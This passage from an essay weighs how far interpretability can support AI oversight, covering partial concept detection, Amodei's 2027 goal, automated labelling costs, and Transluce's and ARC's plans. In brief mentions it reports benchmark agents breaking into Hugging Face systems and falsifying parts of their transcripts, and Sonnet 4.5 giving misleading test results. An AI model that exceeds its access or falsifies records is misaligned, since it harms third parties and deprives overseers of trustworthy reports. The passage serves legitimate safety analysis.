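*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a July 2025 interview in which Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "robust guarantees". Wiblin, the interviewer, presents a more modest hope that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, provided other safety techniques fill the gaps.

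A tool that misses some concepts may be reliable enough to raise alarms but not to explain answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of detecting any given concept and its misses are independent. If a dangerous plan involves five concepts and detecting any one of them raises an alarm, the tool misses the plan with a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If an explanation needs all five concepts, as one for the Kobe Bryant prompt might, the tool finds them all with a probability of $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

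This calculation probably overstates the alarm's reliability, because real misses are unlikely to be independent. A tool trained on ordinary text might miss every sign of an unusual plan at once, much as circuit tracing failed on the scrambled malware request. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases applies to partial knowledge too.

Partial knowledge can be enough to decide which transcripts a person should read or which training data to repair. It can't support a claim that a model will never do something, and it may not be enough for someone who wants to contest a single decision. For now, there is a strong case for putting urgent safety work ahead of a complete understanding of a frontier model. The case for giving up on complete explanations of particular answers is weaker, because such explanations, at least to a stated tolerance, could be much shorter than an explanation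 of the whole model.

Investigators sometimes have no information about a model's internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents running an OpenAI security benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. In that case, even partial knowledge of the model's internals would have been an improvement, and the lack of access was a more immediate problem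 than the lack of a complete theory.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set the company the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and would make AI usable in finance and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

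Detecting most problems doesn't require complete explanations, but blocking every jailbreak would require something close to a guarantee over all prompts. As of December 2026, Anthropic has made progress towards detecting most problems but hasn't shown that it can do so reliably. Its tools helped expose Sonnet 4.5's misleading test results and find the faulty data behind the Russian replies, but they gave inconclusive results about what Mythos 5 believed during the security incidents.

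It will be hard to tell whether the goal was met, even after 2027, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can instead plant problems in a model and count how many an investigator finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than real ones.

Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. By that comparison, even a successful scanner would fall well short of explaining an answer.

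### Does automation change the cost?

Automation has made labelling cheap. Transluce's descriptions cost about five cents per neuron, and researchers can reuse them for every answer. Experiments on a particular answer are harder to reuse. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, so changing each one once at every token of a 2,000-token answer would take 572 million experiments. Testing every pair of neurons would take about 41 billion experiments for a single token.

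Agents would therefore have to choose which experiments to run, as human researchers do now. They could still try far more hypotheses than people can, so Cammarata's optimism is worth taking seriously. But someone has to check that the agents tested their explanations. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code small circuits to explain, it often didn't test its explanations. Automation also doesn't make a long explanation easier for a person to understand.

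*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), Transluce's latest plan, aims to reduce the work needed to answer each question. It proposes training an AI assistant on a large collection of experiments on another model, then rewarding it for success on oversight tasks with verified answers. Users could ask the assistant whether the other model is trying to solve a particular task or only gaming the score, or whether its chain of thought affected its answer. The assistant would turn the question into something testable, produce data that meets the test, and give people good reason to trust the result. Most of the work would go into training the assistant, and each further question would take little more. As of July 2026 this was still a plan, but if it works, users could get reliable answers to narrow questions without a complete explanation.

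Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about the limits of human memory doesn't apply to the Alignment Research Center's approach, because only a program has to use the explanation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the process that the organisation hopes to develop:

1. Monitor a model's training and detect new structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
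3. Estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, even if no test has ever produced such a failure.
4. Train the model further to lower that estimate.

This process would produce a failure rate. A patient who asked why a model had advised against an operation might learn how rarely the model makes dangerous mistakes, but not the reason for the advice.
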